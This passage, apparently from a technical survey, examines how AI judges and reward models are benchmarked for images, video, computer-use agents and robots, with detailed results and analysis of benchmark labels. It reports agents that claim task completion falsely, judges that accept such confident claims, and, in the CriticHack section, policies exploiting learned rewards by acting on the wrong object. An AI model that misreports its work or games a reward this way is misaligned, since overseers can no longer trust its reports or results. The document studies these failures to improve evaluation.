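A sensible procedure is to rule out weak reward models by their accuracy, preferably measured on prompts like those planned for training, and then run a short training trial with the remaining two or three. During the trial, people or a separate judge should score samples of the policy's new responses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the reward being optimized and a held-out reference reward as a measure of overoptimization. The two rewards must be on a common scale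 to be compared. It makes sense to stop the trial if the gap widens, and to read the responses if they steadily get longer.

The trial also has to be long enough for problems to appear. With Wang and colleagues' smallest reward model, the policy was still usable at step 350 in the least stable set-up, so a 100-step trial would probably have shown no problems.

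## Judging images, video and recordings of computer use

Most of the judges described so far evaluated only text. When a response describes a photograph, or the thing being judged is a video or screen recording, the judge must also interpret visual input. It can misread an image, or read it correctly and reason badly about it. It can also choose the right answer without using the image. For example, if one answer about a photograph of a kitchen mentions a kettle and the other mentions a giraffe, a judge could pick the likelier answer without the photograph.

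### Answers about images

Vision-language models (VLMs) read images together with text. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 of them as judges on 1,250 pairs of answers to questions about an image. Of these pairs, 749 test for hallucination (describing things that aren't in the picture), 318 need academic or mathematical reasoning, and 183 come from general requests.

To make the hallucination and general pairs hard, the team had four small VLMs judge a large pool of existing preference pairs and kept only those that all four got wrong. People then removed mislabelled and ambiguous pairs, which reduced the set from 3,785 pairs to 932. The reasoning pairs were not filtered this way. Commercial models wrote their answers, GPT-4o drafted the labels, and people checked the labels.

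The best judges in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, averaged 62.5% and 62.4% across the three categories. In January 2025, *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) reported 70.0% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Current VLMs probably do much better.

Li and colleagues conclude that judges make more errors in perception than in reasoning. Error rates were above 67% on questions about whether an object was present or what it was, and 41.8% on reasoning questions. But the filter removed easy perception pairs and kept easy reasoning pairs, so perception would have looked harder even if the judges were equally good at both.

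The filter also explains why some judges scored below 50%. Qwen2-VL-72B got 39.5% of the 1,250 pairs right, a score so low that random guessing would almost never produce it. One of the four filtering models was Qwen2-VL-7B, a smaller model from the same family, so the test contains many pairs that mislead that family. The scores still reflected how useful the judges were for choosing among sampled answers to MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images. The accuracy of the chosen answers had a correlation above 0.9 with the judges' benchmark scores.

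*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) covers a wider range of tasks, with 5,211 response pairs on general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short questions about images. Experts paid $250 an hour labeled the long answers that had no answer key. Three annotators judged each pair in the general categories.

For the knowledge and mathematics questions in Multimodal RewardBench, the same model wrote both the right and the wrong answer, so style does little to distinguish them. Experts also read the reasoning behind the right answers and discarded 40% of the samples because that reasoning was flawed. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared the top score, 72%. A successor, Multimodal RewardBench 2, also covers images that models generate or edit.

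A judge could get 508 of the safety pairs in the original test right without looking at the image. In these pairs, the prompt shows a person and asks, for example, whether the person is rich or poor. The right answer is always "unclear", because a photograph can't settle the question. This is still a reasonable thing to test.

### Taking the picture away

The simplest way to find out how much a judge relies on the picture is to run the test again without it. Suppose a judge gets 72% of pairs right with the images and 65% without them. If it can settle a share $g$ of the pairs from the text and guesses on the rest, then

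$$g + \frac{1-g}{2} = 0.65,$$

so $g$ is 0.30. With the images, those text-only pairs supply 30 of the judge's 72 points. It earns the other 42 on the 70% of pairs where the image matters, which is an accuracy of 60%. The judge is much closer to chance at looking than its headline score suggests.

A stricter control keeps the words the same and changes what happens in the picture. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) does this with 100 recordings from simulated rooms. Each has a second version in which the same sequence of actions has different effects and the task fails. A judge that relied only on the actions would give both versions the same verdict and score 50%.

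Gemini 3 Flash scored 72% and GPT-5.4 scored 59%. GPT-5.4 rejected 90% of the failures, but also 72% of the successes. Showing the judges a successful attempt for comparison lowered their scores to 59% and 55%.

### Generated images and video

A judge can also evaluate generated images and video. *Omni-Reward* (2025) lists several such tests, including MJ-Bench and GenAI-Bench for images. VideoGen-RewardBench covers video and separates visual quality, motion quality and how well the video matches the prompt.

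The labels are the weak point of these tests because people barely agreed with one another in the image and video preference data that Omar and colleagues examined. Test builders will probably get more consistent labels by asking narrower questions, such as whether the dog in the video catches the ball. But a judge that receives one frame per second may miss the catch, so the frame rate belongs in the published description of the test.

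### Runs that only look finished

A recording of computer use, called a trajectory, usually consists of screenshots and the clicks and keystrokes of the agent (the model operating the computer), often with the agent's stated reason for each action. The judge has to decide whether the agent completed the task. The main difficulty is detecting a *false success*, a failed attempt that looks complete or that the agent reports as complete.

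*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes how an agent may report that it clicked a button when the click missed, or that it filled in one spreadsheet cell when it edited another. An agent can also type the correct formula but close the window before saving, so that every screenshot looks right but the file on the disk is unchanged. The paper's system lets its judge inspect files and databases on the live machine. In an offline test, the machine is usually no longer available, so anyone building a test that includes such failures should store the final files with the recording.

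### Steps, web sessions and plans

Three tests of agent judges have similar names but use different kinds of labels. *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) labels single steps. Each of its 1,136 items gives the situation at one point in a task and two possible responses. The settings include phones, websites, driving and Minecraft. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest average accuracy, 61.6%. On safety, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 22.4%, so it usually chose the unsafe response.

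A label on a single step doesn't show whether the task succeeded, because an agent can make a sensible click in a run that fails or recover from a bad click.

For *AgentRewardBench* (without the hyphen; Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025), experts reviewed 1,302 whole web sessions and recorded whether the agent succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself. The study found that common rule-based checks tend to miss real successes. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) notes that every judge in the earlier study had a precision below 70%, meaning that more than 30% of the runs it passed were failures.

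*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) ran more recent judges on 292 of these web sessions in November 2026, using text descriptions of the pages and no screenshots. General models had a precision of 77% to 89% but passed only 35% to 65% of the real successes. A small specialized model, Kev-4B, passed 88.0% of the real successes with a precision of 65.3%. All the judges were good at spotting repetition and poor at spotting side effects, but the side-effect result is imprecise because only 19 runs had them.

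*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 labeled pairs of whole, text-only trajectories in which an agent calls software tools. The pairs cover planning, recovering from errors, refusing unsafe requests and recognizing when the available tools don't help. The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0%, and several judges fell below chance on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens.

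A panel of language models supplied those labels. People then audited 291 pairs, and two annotators agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.86). This agreement shows that people can judge the pairs consistently, but not how often they agreed with the panel, which users of the labels need to know. Qwen-Plus also wrote some of the trajectories, so its narrow lead is somewhat suspect.

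| Test | What the judge receives | What the label records | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-RewardBench | Two responses at one step | Which response is right | Existing answers and automatic checks, then a human check |
| AgentRewardBench | One web session | Success, side effects, repetition | An expert |
| Plan-RewardBench | Two text records of tool use | Which run is better | Language models, with a human audit |

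### How OSReward got its labels

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) is a much broader test. Its 1,019 trajectories come from websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows. Annotators wrote about 1,500 tasks, and their colleagues rejected nearly half of them as ambiguous, impossible or poorly matched to the software. Agents running on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted the remaining tasks in runs of up to 100 steps.

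Three annotators independently marked each of 1,128 usable trajectories as a success or a failure, and wrote down why. They reviewed every screenshot, action and thought. A correct answer counted as a failure if the agent hadn't found or confirmed it on the computer. The judges later received the same rule.

The three agreed on 75% of the trajectories. Two senior reviewers settled the labels of the other 282 by discussion. The team discarded 109 trajectories with remaining quality problems, which left 440 successes and 579 failures. Including a further review of the hardest items, the labelling took about 800 hours, or about 47 minutes for each trajectory in the final set.

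Sun and colleagues report a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797 for the first round. If all three annotators agreed on 75% of the items and split two to one on the rest, pairs of annotators agreed 83.3% of the time on average. Chance agreement on a pass/fail label is at least 50%, so the ordinary alpha is at most 0.67. An alpha of 0.67 would still be far higher than the figures for most preference data, but it would mean the labels are less reliable than 0.797 suggests.

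### Ninety per cent, then seventy

Each of the 27 judges saw the last five screenshots of a run and the agent's thoughts and actions from every step. None could use tools. These are six of the results:

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes passed | Failures caught | Accuracy on hard set | Hard failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
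| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 59.2% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 1.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8's lead of two trajectories over GPT-5.5 is not evidence that it is better. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest balanced accuracy, and GPT-5.5 reached 90.4% when it reasoned for longer.

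On the hard set, a subset of 284 trajectories, the best accuracy fell to 69.7% and the judges averaged 52%. Because 198 of these trajectories failed, a judge that always answered "fail" would also score 69.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 got the same number right, but its balanced accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 50% for always answering "fail", so it could somewhat distinguish successful trajectories from failed ones.

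Because the hard set is part of the full set, we can calculate the judges' accuracy on the other 735 trajectories. Claude Opus 4.8 got about 97% of them right, and even Qwen3-VL-30B got about 84%. Roughly four-fifths of the best judge's errors were in the hard set. Its overall accuracy depends heavily on how many hard cases the builders included, so its 90% here may not hold on another collection of runs.

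### Why judges pass failed runs

Together, the judges accepted three failed runs for every successful run they rejected. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. The test contains more failed runs than successful ones, but equal error rates on the two would have produced a ratio of only 1.3 to one. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge passed a run in which the agent had stopped short of the goal.

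Sun and colleagues write that this mistake made up at least 48% of every judge's errors. Their results contradict this for GPT-5.2, which rejected about 119 successes and accepted only about 45 failures. Judges are usually too lenient, but a developer should measure leniency in the particular judge rather than assume it.

To find the cause, the team changed one part of the judges' input at a time:

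| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's thoughts and actions | −7.2 points on average | 22.7% |
| Remove the thoughts only | −1.8 points on average | 11.6% |
| Use different screenshots, or remove the markers showing clicks | Less than half a point when the screenshots changed; no loss without the markers | 5–7% |
| Run the same judge again at a temperature of 0.7 | Little change | 6–9% |

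Varying the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen also changed accuracy by only two or three points, with no trend. The third row shows no more changed verdicts than a rerun would produce. That much noise matters mainly in training, where each verdict is used as a reward.

Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screen, and so accept failed runs that end with a confident claim of success. This is plausible, and some of their case studies illustrate it. In one, several judges accepted a run in which the agent never ran a required command.

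The input changes are weaker evidence for it than they seem. An agent's actions include the text it typed and what it did long before the last five screenshots, so a judge that isn't shown the actions loses information. Removing only the thoughts also lowered accuracy a little, so on average the thoughts helped. No version of the test removed all the screenshots. A more direct experiment would reverse only the agent's closing claim and count how many verdicts change.

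Seeing only the last five screenshots limits judges in some cases. On OSWorld, an older set of desktop tasks with its own checking programs, eight judges' accuracy fell from 76% to 57% once runs exceeded 16 steps. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to evidence missing from the final screenshots. Their results stayed flat when judges saw up to sixteen screenshots, but sixteen cover only a small part of a 100-step run, so a judge with the whole recording might still do better.

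Combining judges helped little, because they tend to be wrong about the same trajectories. A majority vote of the top three scored about one point higher than the best judge alone. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of trajectories, which the researchers read as a sign of unused potential. That figure is weak evidence of what a better way of combining judges could achieve, because a pool of one judge that passes every trajectory and one that fails every trajectory would reach 100%.

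### A smaller, stricter judge

The strongest judges are expensive to run at the scale of training. Judging the full set once with GPT-5.5 costs about $45 at list prices, and a modest training run might need 50,000 verdicts. Sun and colleagues therefore trained their own judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, which can judge the full set for $1.36. They had several strong judges label a separate collection of trajectories and kept those on which nearly all the judges agreed. They trained the model on these labels, then used a short round of reinforcement learning that focused on false successes.

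The model's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.1% on the full set and from 39.4% to 60.2% on the hard set. Most of the gain on the hard set came from the model becoming stricter, since most runs in that set failed. Balanced accuracy there rose by only 6 points, from 55.9% to 61.9%, because the model caught many more failed runs but accepted fewer successful ones. The strictness carried over to three older benchmarks not used in training. A mistake shared by all the strong judges could still have entered the training labels.

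### How certain are the hard labels?

The hard set comes mostly from trajectories that the annotators disagreed about, so its labels are the least certain in the benchmark. Senior reviewers re-examined 373 candidates for the set, corrected 18 labels (about 5%) that were still wrong after the earlier process, and kept 284 candidates. Sun and colleagues take this second review as evidence that bad labels don't explain the set's difficulty.

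The earlier formula for noisy labels supports their main point. If the errors in the hard labels are independent of the judge's, Claude Opus 4.8's measured 69.7% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 72% if 5% of those labels are still wrong, and 75% if 10% are. For its true accuracy to also be 89.7% on the hard set, about a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong, which is hard to believe after two rounds of senior review.

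A few wrong labels could easily reorder judges that are only two points apart on 284 items. The set is deliberately weighted towards failures that look like successes and successes that took a messy route, so its 69.7% isn't an estimate of accuracy on difficult work in general. All 27 judges predate the models of autumn 2026, so the figures show how well judges performed in the first half of that year.

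### Phones and long desktop tasks

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, August 2026) tested judges on 931 phone trajectories. Two to four people labelled each trajectory, and pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt, reached 90.9%. It received the agent's actions and up to 48 small screenshots, but not the agent's thoughts.

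Here, increasing the number of screenshots from one to 48 raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model. The most likely reason this differs from OSReward's result is that OSReward's judges could read the agent's running commentary, which made earlier screenshots partly redundant. Text can still work well for judging phone tasks, where a method that relies mainly on the actions and a list describing the on-screen elements scored 79% to 88%.

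The direction of the errors also changed. In OSReward, GPT-5-mini erred towards passing runs. On the phone runs that at least four of five more elaborate judging methods got wrong, 30 of its 48 mistakes were successful runs it rejected, while 71 of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 78 mistakes were failed runs it accepted. The same model can apparently be strict or lenient depending on its instructions and the runs it judges.

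Wang, Gu and colleagues also trained a small phone agent on four rewards. The agent trained with a rule-based checker, which was 94.6% accurate, completed 54.6% of the easier tasks. The one trained with GPT-5-mini, which was 92.2% accurate, completed 45.4%. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were both 88.8% accurate, and their agents completed 42.6% and 39.9%. GPT-5.2 accepted fewer failed attempts, which may explain its agent's small lead, but the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

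AgentHorizon, the October 2026 test by Lù and colleagues, leaves out the agent's own account of what it did. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one on a desktop computer, typically in about 120 steps. Swapping the two recordings pairs each instruction with a competent run of the wrong task. In one swapped item, the finished logo has a pentagon where the instruction asked for a triangle. The benchmark has 523 matched items and 850 swapped ones.

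As a control, the researchers hid the instruction from one judge, Qwen 3.6 27B. It passed 98.9% of both the matched and the swapped recordings, so its verdicts showed no sign of a cue in the recordings themselves. Comparing its confidence on the two groups would be a more sensitive check, because a judge that passes nearly everything could still give one group slightly higher confidence scores.

GPT-5.5, using tools to search the recording, had the best balanced accuracy on the harder items, 80.9%. It caught 90.0% of the mismatches but passed only 71.8% of the valid runs, and the runner-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was even stricter. This is the reverse of the usual pattern in OSReward. One plausible reason is that people made these recordings, so no agent claimed to have succeeded.

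Access to tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy from 68.6% to 80.9% but lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's from 77.6% to 70.4%. Unwanted side effects were the hardest failures for the main judges to identify. In one swapped recording, the user's project update went to a company-wide channel, but Claude Opus 4.7 still marked the run as a pass.

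## Judging robot behaviour

A judge of robot behaviour receives an instruction, such as "put the mug in the sink", and frames from one or more cameras. It returns a progress rating or a probability of success. This is like judging a recording of computer use, except that there is no saved file to check afterwards. Developers want such judges because otherwise, to train a robot in the real world, a person has to label every attempt or write a reward formula for each task.

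### What the camera misses

A gripper can close around a handle without holding it firmly, and video may not show the difference. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Robometer* that their reward model cannot observe contact forces or grasp stability. It may therefore miss a failure until the effects become visible.

For *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), one person watched 200 clips from public robot datasets and couldn't tell in 65 whether the robot had succeeded. Wrist cameras often don't show the object or its target, and some recordings stop too early to show the outcome. A judge that receives only ten frames can also miss a brief spill that happens between two of them.

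Partial progress is hard to define. Suppose a robot carries a cup most of the way to a shelf and then drops it. One annotator might rate how close the cup got to the shelf, while another might rate where it ended up. Builders often label a successful demonstration by elapsed time, so the halfway frame counts as 50% progress. This doesn't work for failed attempts, because progress can rise and fall during them.

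Stored robot data also consist mostly of successes, because people usually record demonstrations to teach a robot the right movements. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy argue in a 2026 position paper, *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, that reward models need examples of bad behaviour to be reliable. But collecting failures on a real robot is slow, so reward model builders often create them artificially.

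### Turning successes into failures

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, January 2026) includes two reward models and a benchmark, RoboRewardBench, which has 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. Of these, 1,000 episodes, including natural failures, come from RoboArena, where people tested robot policies and scored the attempts. The other 1,831 come from 22 collections of successful demonstrations.

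The team turned demonstrations into failures by either changing the instruction paired with a video or keeping the instruction and cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot, and a partial success if it is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf.

Each episode has a rating for its final state:

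1. Nothing relevant to the task has changed.
2. There is a small but insufficient change towards the goal.
3. There is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet.
4. Only one minor requirement is unmet.
5. Every requirement is met.

Lee and colleagues chose ratings over pass/fail labels after an experiment in simulation. Policies trained on a learned progress rating did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true reward, while those trained on a learned pass/fail reward did clearly worse.

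They tested 22 VLMs by mean absolute error (MAE). Four of them did worse than the 1.2 expected from always answering 3 when ratings are evenly spread. These are some of the others:

| Judge | MAE, whole benchmark | MAE, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
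| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The overall score weights the 23 data sources equally. RoboArena supplies 35% of the episodes but only about 4% of the score, so the ranking mostly reflects how well judges handle demonstrations and manufactured failures. The last column is more relevant than the overall score for choosing a judge to assess robot failures that occur naturally.

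The training experiments are consistent with this. Removing manufactured failures from the 4-billion-parameter model's training data raised its overall MAE from 0.845 to 1.450, but slightly improved its MAE on RoboArena, from 0.806 to 0.797. Lee and colleagues conclude that manufactured failures teach a model to generalize across robots. That may be right, but outside RoboArena the test contains no natural failures, so the gain there could also come from training on the same kind of manufactured failures that the test uses.

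Results also varied widely between sources, with GPT-5's MAE at 0.283 on one and 1.366 on another. Some errors are easy for a person to spot. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. When the researchers prompted it to describe the first video, it generated a description in which the gripper had grasped the handle and dragged the box.

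### One reviewer, with the answer in view

A person checked every label in RoboRewardBench, but the check was fairly weak. One reviewer saw each episode with its proposed rating and GPT-5 mini's written reason for approving it, then accepted or rejected the rating. The team discarded the rejected episodes. Reviewers who see a plausible rating with a reason attached will probably accept some ratings they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Because each episode had only one reviewer, we also can't measure how often two people would agree.

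GPT-5 mini helped plan the changed instructions and filtered out manufactured failures when it disagreed with their proposed ratings. It was then tested on the resulting benchmark and came second, ahead of the larger GPT-5. It beat Qwen3-VL-8B by 0.20 on the whole benchmark but was slightly behind it on RoboArena, where people gave the original scores. We would expect this pattern if the filter favoured GPT-5 mini, although RoboArena and the rest of the benchmark also differ in their robots and tasks.

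Cutting videos short could also leave a finished task with a "partial" label. Liang and colleagues watched ten recordings from each of their own data sources and marked when the robot had finished. In Berkeley RPT, which RoboRewardBench also uses, most of the tasks were complete by 76% of the way through the recording. A late cut there could come after the robot had finished, and only the model's filter and the single reviewer could catch the wrong label.

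To find out how much these problems matter, a second person could rate perhaps 200 episodes without seeing the stored ratings. The test conditions also need checking. Kwok and colleagues measured RoboReward-8B's MAE on the benchmark as 1.11, which would have put it 16th in the original ranking instead of first. Differences in sampling or set-up could explain this, so a developer should rerun every judge under the same conditions before comparing scores. RoboReward-8B also picked the better attempt in 81.4% of video pairs, compared with 87.4% for Kwok and colleagues' own method on the same pairs.

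### Learning from comparisons

Robometer, which came out in March 2026, can learn from failures that have no progress rating. Its training data include more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. In each training example, the model sees one instruction and two videos and predicts which video better completes the task. It also predicts progress and success for each frame of the first video. The pairs come from three sources:

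- Two attempts at the same task, one of them known to be better.
- Videos of two different tasks, with the instruction for only one of them. The other video should lose and receive zero progress.
- A demonstration and an altered copy that runs partly backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

Every video has eight frames, so Robometer cannot use length as a sign of quality. It compares two videos by processing them together, whereas a Bradley-Terry model would score each one separately. In use, Robometer can also score a single video.

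Liang and colleagues tested Robometer and two RoboReward models on 976 new recordings from three institutions, which none of the models had trained on. They measured Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64, RoboReward-4B 0.50 and RoboReward-8B 0.47. With only RoboReward's training data, Robometer scored 0.55. Much of its advantage therefore came from having more data. RoboReward also has only five possible ratings, and ties lower this version of Kendall's correlation.

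The larger RoboReward model did slightly worse than the smaller one here, although it did much better on RoboRewardBench. How two judges rank can therefore depend on whose robots are in the test.

Training versions of Robometer with and without comparisons also showed that a popular measure can miss large differences:

| Training | Correlation of progress with time, successes only | Kendall's correlation, all attempts | Average score gap between successes and failures |
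|---|---|---|---|
| Progress ratings only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Adding comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Adding failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The correlation with time barely changed while the model's ability to rank good and bad attempts doubled. A builder therefore shouldn't use that correlation to choose a judge that has to recognize failure.

Liang and colleagues also trained a real robot with Robometer's scores. On one task, its success rate rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% when RoboReward-4B supplied the scores. They report that RoboReward often gave top ratings to attempts where the robot picked up the wrong object.

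### Success detection on unfamiliar robots

RoboJev-27B, from October 2026, estimates only the probability that the robot completed the task by the end. It takes as input ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any others.

RoboJev's balanced accuracy was 95.2% on 268 attempts by the SO-101, a type of robot arm in its training data. The model that Chen started from scored 88.1% with the same images. On 459 attempts from laboratories and robots that were not in the robot training data, RoboJev scored 78.2% and the starting model 79.4%. The extra training helped with the familiar arm but apparently didn't carry over to new ones. RoboJev's probabilities also became less reliable, with an expected calibration error of 0.148 instead of 0.032.

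Robometer's balanced accuracy on the same 459 attempts was only 59.8%, even though the attempts come from its own developers' evaluation data. Its AUROC was 0.818, so its scores separated successes from failures much better than its pass/fail verdicts did. The low accuracy was probably due to the pass mark of 0.5, which a developer could adjust using some labelled attempts from the new robot.

Chen's third test used the 200 public clips. RoboJev was right on 126 of the 135 clear ones, or 93.3%. Chen published the 65 unclear clips but left them out of the accuracy figure. A deployed judge will have to return a verdict on such clips too. If RoboJev could only guess on them and got half right, its accuracy on all 200 would be about 79%. A system that accepts "can't tell" as a verdict could send these clips to a person or request another camera angle.

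### Progress that goes backwards

When a robot drops a bottle and picks it up again, it loses progress and then regains it. A measure based on whether scores rise over time penalizes a judge that correctly lowers its score after the drop. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by introducing a dataset of 3,156 episodes of parcel handling and medicine-bottle scanning. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames in which the robot was making a mistake, which happened in 263 episodes.

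A formula turns these marks into gold progress values. Progress rises in a straight line through each stage, except during a mistake, when it falls no faster than it had been rising. It then climbs quickly enough to reach the end of the stage on time.

Suppose a 100-frame stage covers progress from 0.25 to 0.50, and a mistake lasts from frame 40 to frame 60. Progress reaches 0.35 before the mistake, falls to 0.30 during it, and then rises twice as fast as before. The drop depends on how long the mistake lasts, so a dropped bottle and a slight slip of equal length lower progress by the same amount. These gold values are good for testing whether a judge detects a setback, but they don't measure how bad the setback was.

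The accompanying model, REMORA, keeps a memory of earlier frames and predicts a probability for each level of progress. These probabilities often have several peaks, because similar images can belong to different stages. REMORA picks the peak closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, picking this peak gave an MAE of 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.060 when the researchers took the median of the same probabilities. An earlier method, SARM, had an MAE of 0.035 and ranked the frames slightly better.

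Most of that error comes from ordinary frames. Mistakes take up only about 3% of the labelled bottle frames, and only one of the 196 parcel test episodes contains a mistake. Reporting the error on mistake frames separately would show more directly whether a judge detects mistakes. Every episode ends in success, so the dataset can't be used to test whether a judge recognizes an attempt that never recovers from a mistake.

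### Does a better score lead to a better robot?

| Comparison | Rewards compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, simulation | One model at different stages of training, three tasks | *r* = 0.83 between accuracy and the policy's performance |
| Lee and colleagues, real robot | Two reward models, two tasks | The more accurate model trained better policies |
| *The Right Kind of Wrong*, real robot | Five versions of Robometer, three tasks | *r* = 0.40 for ranking attempts and 0.24 for detecting success |

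Lee and colleagues trained policies on the real robot to move a toy monkey and to open a drawer. With rewards from RoboReward-8B, the policies succeeded 50% of the time on the monkey task and 80% on the drawer task. The rates were 10% and 45% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, and 75% and 90% with a person giving the rewards. These differences are large, but with only two reward models, the order of their success rates would match their benchmark order half the time by chance.

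Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, adapted Robometer with four kinds of failure data: movements a person guided by hand, a policy's own attempts, videos of people, and simulations. All four raised the average success rate after training, from 40% with the original Robometer to between 60% and 73%, which supports the case for using failure data. However, while ten of the policy's attempts per task improved Robometer's offline scores, twenty made them worse than no adaptation, possibly because the larger set also meant longer training.

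The researchers then compared offline scores with the robot's success rate for all 15 combinations of reward and task. Neither correlation was statistically significant (*p* = 0.14 and 0.39). With 15 points, the 95% interval for the higher correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.76, so the data are consistent with either no relationship or a fairly strong one.

A narrower range of quality could explain much of the difference from Lee and colleagues' 0.83. Their simulation included an untrained model and partly trained ones, which probably differed a lot in accuracy. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared versions of one good reward model, and used the same offline benchmark to choose how much data to train each on, which would have removed some of the weaker versions. By the earlier formula for a narrow range, 0.83 would fall to 0.40 if the scores spread 29% as widely, and to 0.24 if they spread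 17% as widely. Such strong restrictions are conceivable, but the two studies used different accuracy measures, so we can't compare the spreads directly.

Other differences would also weaken the link. The reward in the later study combined Robometer's progress score with a person's success label, which was available whichever version of Robometer was used. The offline test used attempts by two other policies and none by the policy being trained. Each success rate also comes from only 20 trials, so if the true rate is 60%, the estimate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Range probably explains part of the result, but this evidence isn't enough to determine how much.

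One failure was clear in offline testing. On a cup-stacking task, the original Robometer predicted about 50% progress before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups were already stacked. Training with it lowered the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues conclude that offline scores can identify a broken reward but don't reliably rank good ones.

### The wrong drawer

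Developers often trust a reward model if it separates successes from failures and the policy's success rate rises during training. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a case in which both checks pass while the robot increasingly acts on the wrong object.

The main task is to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer further open and doesn't complete the task. The researchers trained copies of one policy on different rewards and tested each copy on 512 fixed starting conditions. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%.

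| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| The simulator's true result | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 95% intervals are about 3 to 5 points either way. Training on the true result raised only the success rate, so the task and the training method don't explain the extra wrong-object failures. A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen steady improvement with all four rewards.

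The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training on the true result.

RoboReward-8B gave attempts that failed because the robot handled the wrong object an average score of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same average as successful attempts. Its average over all attempts was 0.79, although fewer than one in five succeeded. The model ranked first on RoboRewardBench, whose rubric gives the lowest rating for handling the wrong object. It was trained mostly on video of real robots, so the simulated images in this test may have contributed to the errors.

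### How the AUROC hid it

Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850, which looks good. Against wrong-object failures alone it was 0.539, barely better than chance.

AUROC compares every success with every failure, so the overall figure is a weighted average of the figures for each kind of failure. If $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong object}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}.$$

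Here, 82.8% of attempts failed and 14.1% were wrong-object failures, so $\lambda$ is 14.1/82.8, or about 0.17. The AUROC for the other failures must then be about 0.914:

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850.$$

Most of the other failures made little progress and were easy to recognize. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

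Training also changes the mix of failures. After training with Robometer, about 34% of the remaining failures involved the wrong drawer. If the AUROC for each of the two kinds of failure stayed the same, the overall AUROC would fall to about 0.79 even though the judge had not changed. A builder should report AUROC for each important kind of failure and how common each kind is.

### Which outcomes grow

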